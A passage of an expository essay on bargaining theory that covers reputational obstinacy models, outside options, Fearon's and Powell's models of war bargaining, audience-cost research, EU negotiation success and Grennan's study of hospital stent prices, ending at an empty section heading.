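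The order of moves can matter more than the strength of a commitment. Muthoo (1988), in *Bargaining Theory*, considered alternating offers in which each side loses something by backing down. The side that makes the first offer takes the whole surplus, even if it would lose almost nothing by backing down and the other side would lose a great deal. It has no reason to back down, because the other side would then make the next offer and demand everything. This conflicts with Schelling's suggestion that the side with more to lose by backing down should win.

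### The chance that a refusal is real

Most negotiators have no enforceable bet to show, so when they refuse to give way, the other side has to guess whether they mean it. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this uncertainty by assuming that each side is either rational or *obstinate*. An obstinate negotiator always demands the same share and never accepts less. A rational negotiator can pretend to be obstinate for as long as it helps them.

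Suppose two former business partners, Ana and Ben, have to agree on how to divide 100 before either can have any of the money. Each demands 60, and for both of them a gain loses 10% of its value with every year of delay. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana is obstinate, while Ana thinks there is only a 1% chance that Ben is. Both know all these figures.

Ana can have 40 at any time by giving in. If she holds out for a short time *t*, measured in years, the delay costs her about 10% × 40 × *t*, or 4*t*. If Ben gives in during that time, she gets 60 instead of 40. Let λ be the rate at which Ben gives in, so that the chance of his doing so is λ*t* and waiting brings her an average of 20λ*t*. She is indifferent between waiting and giving in when

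20λ = 4, or λ = 0.2 a year.

Ben must give in at this rate for the standoff to continue. If he were slower, Ana would give up immediately, and if he were faster, she would never give in, which would leave Ben nothing to wait for. The same calculation applies to Ana, so she also gives in at a rate of 0.2 a year. More generally, if the two sides demand fractions *a*₁ and *a*₂ of the surplus and side 1 has discount rate *r*₁, side 2 gives in at the rate

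λ₂ = *r*₁(1 − *a*₂) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1).

Only a rational person ever gives in, so each month of refusal makes obstinacy look more likely. At a rate of 0.2 a year, Ben's belief that Ana is obstinate would rise from 10% to certainty in about 11.5 years. Ana's belief that Ben is obstinate starts at 1% and would take about 23 years to get there.

Ana and Ben must become certain of each other's obstinacy at the same moment. Suppose Ben became certain that Ana was obstinate while she still thought he might be rational. If he were rational, he would have no reason to wait and would give in at once. A rational Ana would foresee this and refuse to give in shortly beforehand. Her refusal would then no longer be evidence of obstinacy, so Ben could not have become certain by that moment.

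Ben therefore has to catch up, so he gives in at the start with a probability of 90%. If he doesn't, Ana uses Bayes's rule to raise her estimate of the chance that he is obstinate from 1% to 1% ÷ 10%, or 10%. From then on, the two are evenly matched.

Ana gets 60 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, she is in a standoff worth no more to her than giving in, which is worth 40. If she is rational, she expects 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58. A rational Ben expects 40. In Rubinstein's model, where there is no doubt about either person, each would get about 50.

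If each negotiator has a 10% chance of being obstinate, neither gives in at the start. Each then expects only 40, and on average they lose more than a fifth of the surplus. Delay causes nearly all of this loss, since they never reach agreement only if both are obstinate, which has a 1% chance.

The table shows variations on the example, calculated with the equilibrium formulas in Levin's notes on the model, *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006). The calculations assume that Ben demands 60 in every case and that his suspicion does not depend on what Ana demands.

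| Chance of being obstinate (Ana, Ben) | Ana's demand | Ben's discount rate | Who gives in at once | Rational Ana expects | Rational Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 1% | 60 | 10% | Ben, 90% of the time | 58 | 40 |
| 10%, 10% | 60 | 10% | Nobody | 40 | 40 |
| 1%, 1% | 60 | 20% | Ben, 90% of the time | 58 | 40 |
| 10%, 1% | 70 | 10% | Ben, 78% of the time | 64 | 30 |
| 10%, 1% | 80 | 10% | Nobody | 40 | 20 |
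| 10%, 1% | 90 | 10% | Ana, 68% of the time | 40 | 44 |

Doubling Ben's discount rate helps Ana as much as a tenfold advantage in reputation. Asking for 70 instead of 60 also raises her expected share, but asking for 80 eliminates her advantage. A higher demand leaves Ben less to lose by waiting, so Ana must give in more slowly to keep him indifferent between waiting and giving in. Her refusals are then weaker evidence of obstinacy.

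In Abreu and Gul's full model, rational people choose which obstinate demand to imitate. The more often they make a demand, the less convincing it becomes, so if everyone in Ana's position asked for 70, she could not count on Ben still seeing a 10% chance that she was obstinate.

### How far the theory can be trusted

Reputation can matter even when real obstinacy is rare. Roger Myerson showed that if only one side might be obstinate and offers are frequent, the other side gives in almost immediately, however small the chance of obstinacy. Abreu and Gul build on this result. In their model, admitting to being rational amounts to conceding, so once both sides have made their demands, the results do not depend on who makes offers when. This is an improvement on Rubinstein's model, where the timing of offers affects the split.

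When each side has only a tiny chance of being obstinate, patience again decides the split. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal chances of being obstinate and equal discount rates, and Ana demands 55 out of 100 while Ben demands 60. Ben gives in at once about 40% of the time if the chance is 1%, and about 78% of the time if it is one in a million. As the chance approaches zero, the side with the larger demand becomes almost certain to give in at once, so each can secure about half by demanding half. With unequal discount rates, the shares approach those in Rubinstein's model with rapid offers. Feigning obstinacy earns a negotiator more than patience would only if the other side substantially suspects that the obstinacy is real.

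In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur reaches a similar conclusion about deliberate commitments. If both sides can try to commit but will probably remain free to compromise, the result approaches the weighted Nash solution as their power to commit disappears.

The theory's clear predictions depend on obstinate people having no say over their demands. Sanktjohanser (2025), in *Optimally Stubborn*, lets them choose a demand knowing they won't be able to retreat from it. She compares this to Theresa May's public "red lines" in the Brexit negotiations, since a leader often knows better than foreign governments how much political damage a retreat would do at home. When obstinacy is rare, equilibria between two sides in identical positions range from immediate agreement on an even split to delays that destroy nearly all the surplus. Either side may treat an unexpected demand as a bluff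 and refuse to give way, which discourages people from departing from whatever demands are customary. When obstinacy is common, the two sides either agree at once or face very long delays. The model therefore gives a skilled negotiator much less guidance about what to ask for.

People imitate obstinacy in the laboratory. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) had subjects play Abreu and Gul's game and introduced types who would not move from a fixed demand. Other subjects copied those demands, as the theory predicts. But Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) point out in *Reputational Spillovers* that the subjects made more aggressive demands and fought longer than the theory predicts, as if they thought obstinacy was more common than it was. The experiment doesn't measure how much obstinacy people suspect in an ordinary negotiation, where nobody tells them how common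 it is.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser also cite records from eBay, where only about a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement and many failed after a delay. Substantial obstinacy could explain this, but so could buyers and sellers concealing their reservation values.

### Refusing someone who can leave

A good alternative can make it pointless to pretend to be obstinate. Suppose Ana and Ben could each get 45 by leaving for good. Ben would never accept the 40 that Ana's demand for 60 leaves him. If she convinced him that she was obstinate, he would leave, and she would get 45 instead of the 50 or so she could have had by showing she was willing to compromise.

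*On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) proves that obstinacy has no effect if leaving is better than accepting the other side's inflexible demand. There is then a single equilibrium, in which each side reveals that it is rational as soon as possible. A similar result holds if only one side has an outside option, or if the option becomes available only later.

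Their result concerns extreme demands. If Ana asked for 52, Ben would get 48 by giving in, more than he could get by leaving, so pretending to be obstinate might work again. In *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, Fanning (2022) studied a seller and a buyer who could imitate obstinate types with many demands, including moderate ones. He found that rational negotiators always imitate them, even if the buyer has an outside option.

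A believable refusal to give way need not earn a negotiator very much. Suppose an item is worth nothing to the seller and 100 to the buyer, and both know what the buyer could get by leaving. As obstinate negotiators become rarer, the price approaches 50 if leaving is worth 30 to the buyer, and 30 if leaving is worth 70. The outside option principle predicts the same prices.

The seller can do better when it does not know the buyer's value or outside option. It can then in effect make a take-it-or-leave-it offer at any price up to the larger of two amounts, the buyer's lowest possible outside option and half the buyer's lowest possible value. In one of Fanning's examples, every buyer values the item at 1, and outside options are spread evenly between almost 0 and 1. The seller charges about 0.5 and sells to about half of all buyers. Some buyers leave even though a deal could have benefited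 both sides.

A threat to leave can also be more believable if the other side suspects that the person making it is obstinate. In the machine sale, a well-informed buyer ignored the seller's threat to accept a rival's bid of 70 unless it got 85, because carrying out the threat would have cost the seller money. But some sellers might carry it out anyway, and a rational seller could imitate them. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* analyses such threats and finds that being able to set a deadline in this way shifts bargaining power towards the party that can do it. If only one party can set a deadline, the outcome is also unique and efficient.

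### One reputation in several negotiations

Schelling thought a negotiator's refusal to give way is easier to believe when the negotiator has other negotiations under way. A union that bargains with many firms can say a concession to one would weaken it against the others, while a firm that deals with only one union has no such excuse. The argument works only if the result is public, because a union cannot stake its reputation on a result that nobody else will see. A firm might therefore insist on secrecy, or replace part of the wage with benefits that are hard to compare with the original demand.

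Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser found that sharing one reputation across negotiations can also hurt a negotiator. In their model, a government negotiates with two lenders at the same time, and everyone sees every concession. If the government gives in to one lender, the other learns that the government is not obstinate, so in equilibrium the government gives in to both at once.

If neither lender is more likely to be obstinate than the government, the results are the same as in two separate negotiations. Otherwise, the lender with the stronger reputation for obstinacy can wait at first, and only the weaker lender might give in to the government. Because each month of holding out delays both settlements, the weaker lender must give in faster than he would in a separate negotiation (twice as fast if the two debts are equal) to make waiting worthwhile for the government.

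Because the weaker lender is giving in so fast, continued refusal quickly builds his reputation. He then has less need to give in at the start, and the government may have to do so instead. If the government's reputation lies between those of the two lenders, the government and the stronger lender do worse than they would in two separate negotiations, while the weaker lender does better. The government loses more when its dispute with the stronger lender involves more money. Hiding who gave in does not fully solve the problem, because the other lender can still draw conclusions from knowing that an agreement was reached.

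This does not refute Schelling, because the model takes the chance that the government is obstinate as given. Schelling's union uses its other negotiations to create a reason for standing firm, which should raise the chance that the union is obstinate. The two effects can work against each other, so a party in many negotiations cannot assume that the links between them will help it.

Repeated dealings between the same two parties can make commitments more moderate. Pei changes the earlier example so that the parties divide a new surplus every period and each agreement sets the default for the next. A party that stays flexible now risks letting one bad deal become a precedent. If both parties are patient, lose little by committing and dislike unequal shares, there are equilibria in which each commits to exactly half in almost every period. These commitments serve mainly as a defence, and very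 little of the surplus is lost, though other equilibria waste far more.

### What an adviser can supply

Some choices in these models depend on judgement, so advice could improve them. In the example of Ana and Ben, Ana earned about 64 on average when she demanded 70, but only 40 when she demanded 90. A good adviser could help her avoid the higher demand if it could estimate how likely Ben thought she was to be obstinate. It could also tell her when Ben's alternative was good enough to make a show of obstinacy pointless, or when he was probably about to commit himself.

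An adviser can also weaken the other side's commitments. Schelling observed that a negotiator can sometimes show an opponent that its promise to its supporters does not rule out a particular concession. For example, a union leader who has promised pay "in line with productivity" could accept a lower figure if someone suggests a respectable measure of productivity that justifies it. Finding such a measure takes knowledge and ingenuity, but no money or authority.

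A negotiator needs more than advice to make these commitments. The house buyer needs $5,000 to lose and a court that will enforce the bet. The agent needs directors who really can't meet, the union leader needs members who would punish a retreat, and an insurance company needs a record of going to court. An adviser might suggest any of these devices, but a person with no supporters, no assets and no history of refusing bad offers could not use them at short notice. Building a record also means turning down some deals worth accepting.

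Advice cannot bind the person who receives it. Suppose an adviser tells a seller to refuse anything below 90, and the buyer holds firm at 80. An adviser that cares only about this sale will then recommend accepting 80, and a buyer who expects this has no reason to offer more. A delegate that could not change its instructions, much like Schelling's agent, could make the refusal believable.

Being known to have an excellent adviser could even be a handicap. If Ben learned that Ana followed expert advice in everything, he might lower his estimate of the chance that she was obstinate from 10% to 0.1%. Ana would then be the one to give in at once 90% of the time, and her expected share would fall from 58 to 40. She could avoid this by keeping the adviser secret, or by making herself really unable to accept less than 60.

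## How much room do diplomats have when states bargain?

A state that cannot get the border it wants by agreement may try to take it by force. The other state cannot prevent this simply by refusing a deal, the way a firm can keep a machine by refusing to sell it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treated war as an outside option that leaves both sides with losses. His model shows how far diplomacy could change the result.

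### War as a costly outside option

Suppose states A and B both want a territory. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it. The war would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15, measured as fractions of the territory's value. On average, war gives A 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, so A will accept any share above 0.50. It gives B 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, so B will concede up to 0.75. The bargaining range for A's share therefore runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Its width, 0.25, is the sum of the two costs.

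In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, the range runs from *p* − *c*ᴬ to *p* + *c*ᴮ, as long as both figures lie between 0 and 1.

| A's chance of winning | Cost to A | Cost to B | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
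| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Diplomacy can move the outcome only within this range. In the first case, the best diplomat could get A 0.75, and a poor one who understood A's interests would get 0.50. A stronger army shifts the whole range. Its width depends on how much the two sides would lose by fighting, so diplomats have very little room when those losses would be small and a great deal when they would be ruinous.

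Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning. A war over a small island can therefore have high costs even if few people would die in it, and nearly the whole island may be open to negotiation.

### Why states fight anyway

In this model, some settlement is always better for both sides than war, provided that they do not enjoy gambling and can divide the stake. Fearon argued that most explanations of war ignore this. To explain a war, we need to know why a government expected to gain by fighting and also why it could not get the same gain by agreement, with fewer losses.

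The two sides may disagree about who would win. Fearon imagines two players who can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If they agree that the odds are even, fighting is worth $30 to each, and both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. If each is sure of winning, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no division of the $100 can give both that much.

Rational governments with the same information should not disagree like this, so they must know different things. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing Japan's war plans would have made the plans less likely to succeed.

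Governments can also misjudge how much the other side minds fighting. Suppose A knows the odds but thinks B's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0.05 to 0.25, so that B would concede between 0.65 and 0.85 of the territory. A can seize part of the territory and leave B to decide whether to fight. If A takes 0.65, there will be no war. If it takes 0.675, there is a one in eight chance of war, but A does slightly better on average (0.653 instead of 0.650). If A knew B's cost exactly, it could take 0.75 on average and never fight, so in this example that knowledge is worth about a tenth of the territory to A.

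A cannot get that knowledge by asking, because B's answer would be cheap talk. Fearon proves that such statements do not reduce the risk of war in his model. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Even complete honesty might not be enough if governments cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. A will then be able to demand the whole territory, because B would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win. If this year accounts for only a tenth of the territory's total value, A could give B the whole territory for the year and B would gain just 0.10, compared with 0.25 from fighting now. A would be willing to promise moderation next year, but B has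 no reason to believe it. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*, and diplomats cannot solve it with words unless something makes the promise binding.

Fearon also considered disputes over things the parties cannot divide, such as a throne, but thought indivisibility seldom explained a war. States can usually add money or other issues to a deal. A lottery can also settle such a dispute, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Two states could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war, but the loser might still fight.

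### When either side can impose a settlement

We cannot tell from Fearon's range which settlement the two sides will choose. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996) extends Rubinstein's model of alternating offers to include the possibility of imposing a settlement. A state that receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer or go to war. The same model applies to a plaintiff who can go to trial, or to a party that can bring down a coalition government and force an election.

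The result depends on what each side already has. Powell calls a side *dissatisfied* if it would get more by imposing a settlement than by bargaining if neither side could impose one. Suppose A and B currently divide the whole territory between them, both know the costs of war, and both lose little by waiting.

| A's share now | Who would rather fight than keep this division | A's share after bargaining |
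|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | A | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Neither | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | B | 0.75 |

If A has 0.60, both sides would lose by fighting, so neither can credibly threaten war and the border stays where it is. If A has only 0.30, it would rather fight, so B has to offer it 0.50, and under the outside option principle A gets no more than that. In Fearon's version, A could seize 0.75 and leave B to decide whether to start a war. The gap of 0.25 between the two results is the whole width of the bargaining range, and it comes from who can act first rather than from negotiating skill.

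If B does not know how much war would cost A, it in effect makes a final offer, which A either accepts or answers with war. Haggling does not help A, the dissatisfied state, in this model. If several kinds of A, some more willing to fight than others, all made the same counteroffer, B would never offer more in response than it took to satisfy the most warlike of them. That kind of A would gain nothing by waiting, so it would do better to fight immediately. The same reasoning then applies to the most warlike of the remaining kinds.

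In Powell's model, war is least likely when the division of territory that two states expect from fighting is close to the one they already have. Powell used the model to examine an old dispute over whether peace is most secure when two states are equally strong or when one is much stronger. Historical studies had found evidence for each view, and some had found no relationship. In the model, an evenly matched pair can be in great danger of war if one of them holds nearly all the territory. For similar reasons, a plaintiff with a strong case is more likely to go to trial, because the defendant currently has all the money.

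### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government can make its threats more informative by making them costly. Fearon lists five common ways: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and creating domestic political costs that leaders would face if they backed down. Political scientists call these domestic costs *audience costs*.

Fearon set out the theory of audience costs in a 1994 article. Suppose A's president publicly demands 0.70 of the territory, and the voters' punishment for a retreat would hurt the president as much as losing another 0.15. Settling for 0.60 is now worth only 0.45 to the president, less than the 0.50 that war is worth. B must offer at least 0.65 to avoid a war, whereas 0.50 would have been enough before the public demand. The president has *tied their own hands*, much like the union leaders in Schelling's essay.

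A still cannot use the threat to get more than 0.75. The two sides' commitments can also clash, as in Schelling's exchange of binding letters. If B's leader has promised to keep at least 0.40 and would be punished equally severely for breaking that promise, B will concede no more than 0.60. A will accept no less than 0.65, so they go to war.

*Sinking costs* works differently. If A spends 0.05 on mobilising its army, the money is gone whether or not A later backs down, so the spending does not make a retreat more painful. It can still convince B that A cares about the territory, because a government that cared little would probably have saved the money. Real mobilisations often sink costs and also make retreat more painful by putting the government's reputation at stake.

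### Do voters punish empty threats?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, looked for audience costs with experiments embedded in opinion surveys. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president stayed out from the beginning, while in the other, the president threatened to push out the invaders with military force but then did nothing. In both versions, no American troops were sent and the invader ended up in control. About 49% of people disapproved of the president who had made the empty threat, compared with 33% for the president who had stayed out.

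Tomz also varied the invader's strength, motives and type of government, and whether its victory would harm the United States. The penalty of about 16 percentage points appeared in more than one scenario, and it grew when the president did more than make verbal threats before backing down. People who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, incompetence or loss of credibility.

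Part of the penalty may be for making the threat at all. The president who made the empty threat had both threatened force and failed to use it, and some people object to the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, used an experiment to separate the two reactions and found that the public punishes both. Only the punishment for inconsistency gives a leader a reason to carry out a threat, because people who object to the threat itself disapprove whether or not the leader follows through.

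The distinction matters especially in trade disputes. In a survey experiment reported in *Trade Rage Audience Costs and International Trade*, Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down. A foreign government that knew this would have little reason to think that voters would keep the president from backing down. *Audience Costs Among the British Public* reports an experiment with 2,235 people in which empty threats also hurt a British prime minister, though the size of the penalty varied.

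A penalty also has to be large enough to change the leader's decision. If backing down had hurt A's president by only 0.05, B could have avoided war by offering 0.55. Tomz did not compare the political damage from backing down with the political damage from going to war. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck set out to do this by measuring presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. If voters would punish a war with heavy losses even more than a retreat, an unpopular retreat may still be the leader's best choice.

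*Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* gives one explanation for why voters would punish a leader who has just avoided a war. In its model, voters care only about results, but their best rule is to always punish leaders who start a crisis and then back down. Whether they should punish backing down more than going to war depends on the costs of war and on what the country had before the crisis.

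### Do leaders use this tactic?

Survey respondents have just read that the president broke a promise, while real voters may hardly notice. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, therefore looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, concentrating on those where the theory ought to work best, and found hardly any. They concluded that the public did not punish the leader who backed down in the Suez crisis of 1956, which involved the clearest ultimatum. Where audience costs seemed to play a small part, the public had wanted a tough policy before the leader made any threat.

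Snyder and Borghard give several reasons. Leaders usually want to keep their options open, so they warn of "grave consequences" without saying what these are. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no case in which a threat created a commitment that the leader did not already have. Voters also care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches what the leader once said. The Reagan administration, for example, dropped a threat to Nicaragua when it realised that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there after all. Finally, authoritarian governments that receive a threat may know little about democratic politics and not expect voters to matter much.

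The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). According to *Audience costs*, a set of course notes that discusses his article, he studied great-power crises that ended without war and had a democracy on at least one side. He argued that democratic leaders avoided commitments that would be hard to back out of, that their opponents paid little attention to the public commitments they did make, and that other factors explained the outcomes better.

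Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that these claims are hard to reconcile, because leaders need to avoid public commitments only if the commitments restrict them, and in that case opponents should take notice. Some of Trachtenberg's own evidence also supports the theory. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary stirred up nationalist feeling at home, and the government suffered heavy political damage when it accepted what Germans saw as a humiliating defeat. Slantchev added that Fearon's model does not itself imply that democracies make more credible threats, which Fearon offered only as a plausible hypothesis.

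Historical documents may not settle the question. In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu point out that a leader who hoped to use public anger in this way would have good reason not to write the plan down, since voters who learned of it might refuse to cooperate. Some politicians may also do it by instinct. Gartzke and Lupu see no compelling evidence for or against the theory, and do not regard these points as a defence of it.

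Audience costs are also hard to observe. If they are large, sensible leaders will not make threats they might have to abandon, so we should rarely see anyone incur them. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, note that some researchers have called them the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. They tried to get around the problem by estimating each country's audience costs with a statistical model of how governments choose between starting a dispute, standing firm and backing down. In the model, higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because its opponents expect it to stand firm. But they also discourage other countries from challenging it, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco calculate that higher costs everywhere would make the world more peaceful.

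*Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* used a similar method and found audience costs under every type of government, with larger ones in democracies. These costs were sometimes large enough to make war preferable to a concession. The estimates assume that leaders reason as the models describe, which Snyder, Borghard and Trachtenberg doubt.

I find it safer to conclude that audience costs exist but are difficult to use on purpose.

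A public threat gives a leader extra credibility only if the public is paying attention and already cares about the issue, and a diplomat cannot bring about either condition. Baum (2004), in *Going Private*, argues that American presidents often give up this credibility and keep a crisis out of the news, especially when the strategic stakes are modest.

### What the other side notices

A signal works only if the other side interprets it correctly. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo showed Americans pairs of countries in a dispute, with randomly varied characteristics, and asked which country was more likely to stand firm. Respondents paid attention to military strength, the stakes, past behaviour, and costly signals such as mobilising troops or making a public threat. They also thought democracies were less likely to stand firm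 than dictatorships, the opposite of what many supporters of audience cost theory would expect.

The same researchers put similar questions to current and former members of the Israeli parliament. These politicians also saw public threats and troop movements as signs of resolve and thought democracies less resolute. However, the weight they gave a signal varied considerably with their general views on foreign policy. A diplomat who knows a counterpart's views might therefore choose a more convincing signal, although most of what observers look at is outside a diplomat's control.

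Private conversations can be informative too. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), Robert Trager argued that a private threat is risky for the government that makes it, even if no voter ever hears of it. The state that receives the threat may start to arm, look for new allies or become hostile on other issues. A government that does not intend to fight has less reason to accept these risks, so a threat is some evidence that the government making it will fight. This is consistent with Fearon's result, which applies to statements that carry no risk for the speaker. Diplomats can therefore sometimes reveal their governments' intentions without a public ultimatum, and so avoid some wars that neither side wants.

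### Skill and structure in the European Union

Negotiating skill is hard to measure in crises because historians rarely know what each side would have accepted. The European Union offers better evidence because its governments negotiate constantly, and researchers can often find out what each of them wanted before the talks began.

In *A New Statecraft?* (1999), Andrew Moravcsik examined the EU's major treaty negotiations from the 1950s to the Maastricht Treaty. Many scholars had credited the talks' success to energetic officials in Brussels, who supposedly proposed ideas, brokered compromises and rallied support when governments could not. Moravcsik asked whether governments could have done these things themselves, and whether the officials' efforts changed the result. He found that their interventions were mostly redundant or futile, and occasionally did harm. Governments had plenty of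 information and ideas of their own, and there were plenty of people able to mediate.

The main exception was the Single European Act of 1986, which prepared the way for the single market. Officials helped assemble a package of reforms and mobilise businesses that would benefit from it but had not organised themselves. Their expertise was valuable because nobody else was supplying it.

Moravcsik's evidence concerns officials who had no vote on the final treaty, so it does not show that skill is useless to governments. It also leaves out the people who chair the meetings. Jonas Tallberg studied them in *The Power of the Chair* (2010), using cases from the EU, world trade talks and United Nations environmental conferences. Governments hide how much they are willing to concede, and so may miss a deal. A chair can meet each of them in confidence, work out which compromise all of them could accept,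 and draft the text they discuss. Tallberg found that chairs made agreement more likely and could steer it towards the terms they preferred.

The two findings are compatible. A chair has access to confidential information and control over procedure, which an equally talented official without the position would lack. But even a chair has to choose among agreements that the governments prefer to no deal.

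In *Bargaining Success in the European Union* (2004), Stefanie Bailer measured each government's success by how close the final decision was to what it had wanted. She compared the effects of votes and economic size with those of factors within the negotiation. Votes and economic size helped only on some kinds of issue. Governments with extreme demands tended to do worse.

Magnus Lundgren and colleagues reached a similar conclusion more recently in *Bargaining Success in the Reform of the Eurozone* (2019), which covers the reforms negotiated between 2010 and 2015. They found no clear winners and losers, despite Germany's reputation for dominating the talks. Governments did better when their positions were moderate or close to the European Commission's, while their power resources made little difference.

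This way of measuring success cannot separate influence from luck. A government that wanted a moderate outcome will seem successful even if its negotiators never spoke, and one that moved an extreme proposal halfway towards its own position may seem to have failed. A skilled negotiator might also have asked for more than the government wanted. The studies therefore provide little evidence that a few governments regularly win through superior skill, but they cannot show how much a better negotiator would have gained for any particular government.

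## How much do negotiators' results differ because of skill?

Commercial records give clearer evidence about skill than treaty negotiations do, because many buyers negotiate over the same product and researchers can see what each one paid. In *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage*, Grennan (2014) studied the prices that 96 American hospitals paid between 2004 and 2007 for coronary stents, the small metal tubes that hold open blocked arteries. He attributes 79% of the variation in price for the same stent to differences in "bargaining ability".

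### Different prices for the same stent

*Price Discrimination and Bargaining* (Grennan 2011), an earlier paper on the same data, reports that in September 2005 hospitals paid an average of $2,508 for one of the best-selling stents, with prices ranging from $2,100 to $3,280. An average-sized hospital paying prices at the 75th percentile would spend about $300,000 a year more than one paying at the 25th, or roughly the salaries of four nurses. Hospitals keep whatever they save, because insurers' payments do not depend on what the stent cost.

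Hospitals might pay different prices because their doctors want different stents, so Grennan first estimates how much each stent is worth to each hospital. Contracts often fix a price for a year, while doctors' preferences keep changing. When the hospital and the manufacturer agree on a new price, he can see how much use of the stent changes. He finds that doctors are loyal to particular brands and respond little to price.

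From these estimates he calculates a stent's *added value*, the joint gain to the hospital and the manufacturer from dealing with each other, compared with the hospital using other stents at their existing prices. This is how the model accounts for competition. If a rival's stent is almost as good, the added value is small, however badly patients need a stent. The price is then

price = cost + (manufacturer's share × added value).

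Grennan assumes that a given type of stent costs the same to supply to every hospital. He can separate cost from bargaining because only the bargained part of the price changes with the added value. For the stent above, he estimates a cost of $1,103 and an average added value of $4,298, so the bargaining range runs from about $1,100 to $5,400.

The manufacturer's share of the added value, which corresponds to a bargaining weight, averaged 35% for this stent, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across hospitals. A hospital that conceded 27% of the added value instead of 35% would save about $340 a stent. An average-sized hospital that saved that much on every stent would gain more than $300,000 a year.

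The 79% figure comes from comparing how much the manufacturer's share varies across hospitals with how much the added value varies, so it describes the margin above cost, not the whole price. Grennan found that the identities of the hospital and the manufacturer explained 29% of the variation in relative bargaining ability. Another 36% was specific to the pair, and 35% was change over time within a pair. Some hospitals did consistently better than others against all the manufacturers, but the manufacturers were so similar that Grennan could not rule out that they were equally able.

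### What "ability" includes

Bargaining ability in this model is whatever cost, demand and competition don't explain. Grennan acknowledges it could partly be "a measure of our ignorance", though he thinks the consistent differences between hospitals show that it is more than noise.

Differences in patience, which sets the bargaining weight in Rubinstein's model, could alone produce differences of this size. A manufacturer's share of the surplus is 27% at one standard deviation below the average and 43% at one standard deviation above. With rapid offers, the model gives the manufacturer 27% when the hospital's discount rate is 0.37 times the manufacturer's, and 43% when it is 0.75 times. A hospital would therefore need to be only about twice as impatient as its neighbour to produce the gap, which could happen if it were short of cash.

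Politics within the hospital can have a similar effect. Grennan estimates a stent's value from doctors' choices, but administrators negotiate the price. If an administrator cares more about money than the doctors do, and has the authority to act on it, the resulting discount is included in the model's estimate of ability. Hospitals also did better when they bought more of their stents from one manufacturer, at least for the older bare-metal type. Each additional percentage point of market share was associated with about a 5% increase in the hospital's relative ability, probably because some administrators can persuade doctors to switch brands, which gives manufacturers a reason to compete for their business.

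Some hospitals may also know more about what others pay. Grennan and Swanson (2019), in *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, studied a database that lets hospitals compare their prices with those of other members. Hospitals joined at different times between 2009 and 2014, so the researchers could compare price changes at hospitals that had just gained access with those at hospitals that had not. Access made no significant difference for hospitals already paying low or moderate prices for a stent. For hospitals that had been paying a high price and buying in large quantities, the price fell by $71, about 4% of the average price of $1,615.

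The database might have lowered prices by showing negotiators how low a supplier would go, or by showing managers which negotiators were doing badly. Newly launched stents helped to separate these explanations, because at first nobody could look up what other hospitals had paid for them, but negotiators knew their managers could check later. The evidence that information lowered prices was stronger than the evidence that supervision did. The $71 figure underestimates the effect of information when the two sides actually renegotiate, because many hospitals were still bound by old contracts.

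Better-managed hospitals also pay slightly lower prices. In *Hospital management practices and medical device costs*, Grennan, Kim and colleagues (2022) scored heart units at 213 hospitals on practices such as monitoring performance and rewarding staff. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with prices 1.33% lower, a difference of about $61,000 a year on average spending of $4.6 million. Well-managed hospitals may differ in other ways that affect prices, so management may not be the cause. The difference is small compared with the gaps that the stent study attributes to ability.

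### How wide is the range?

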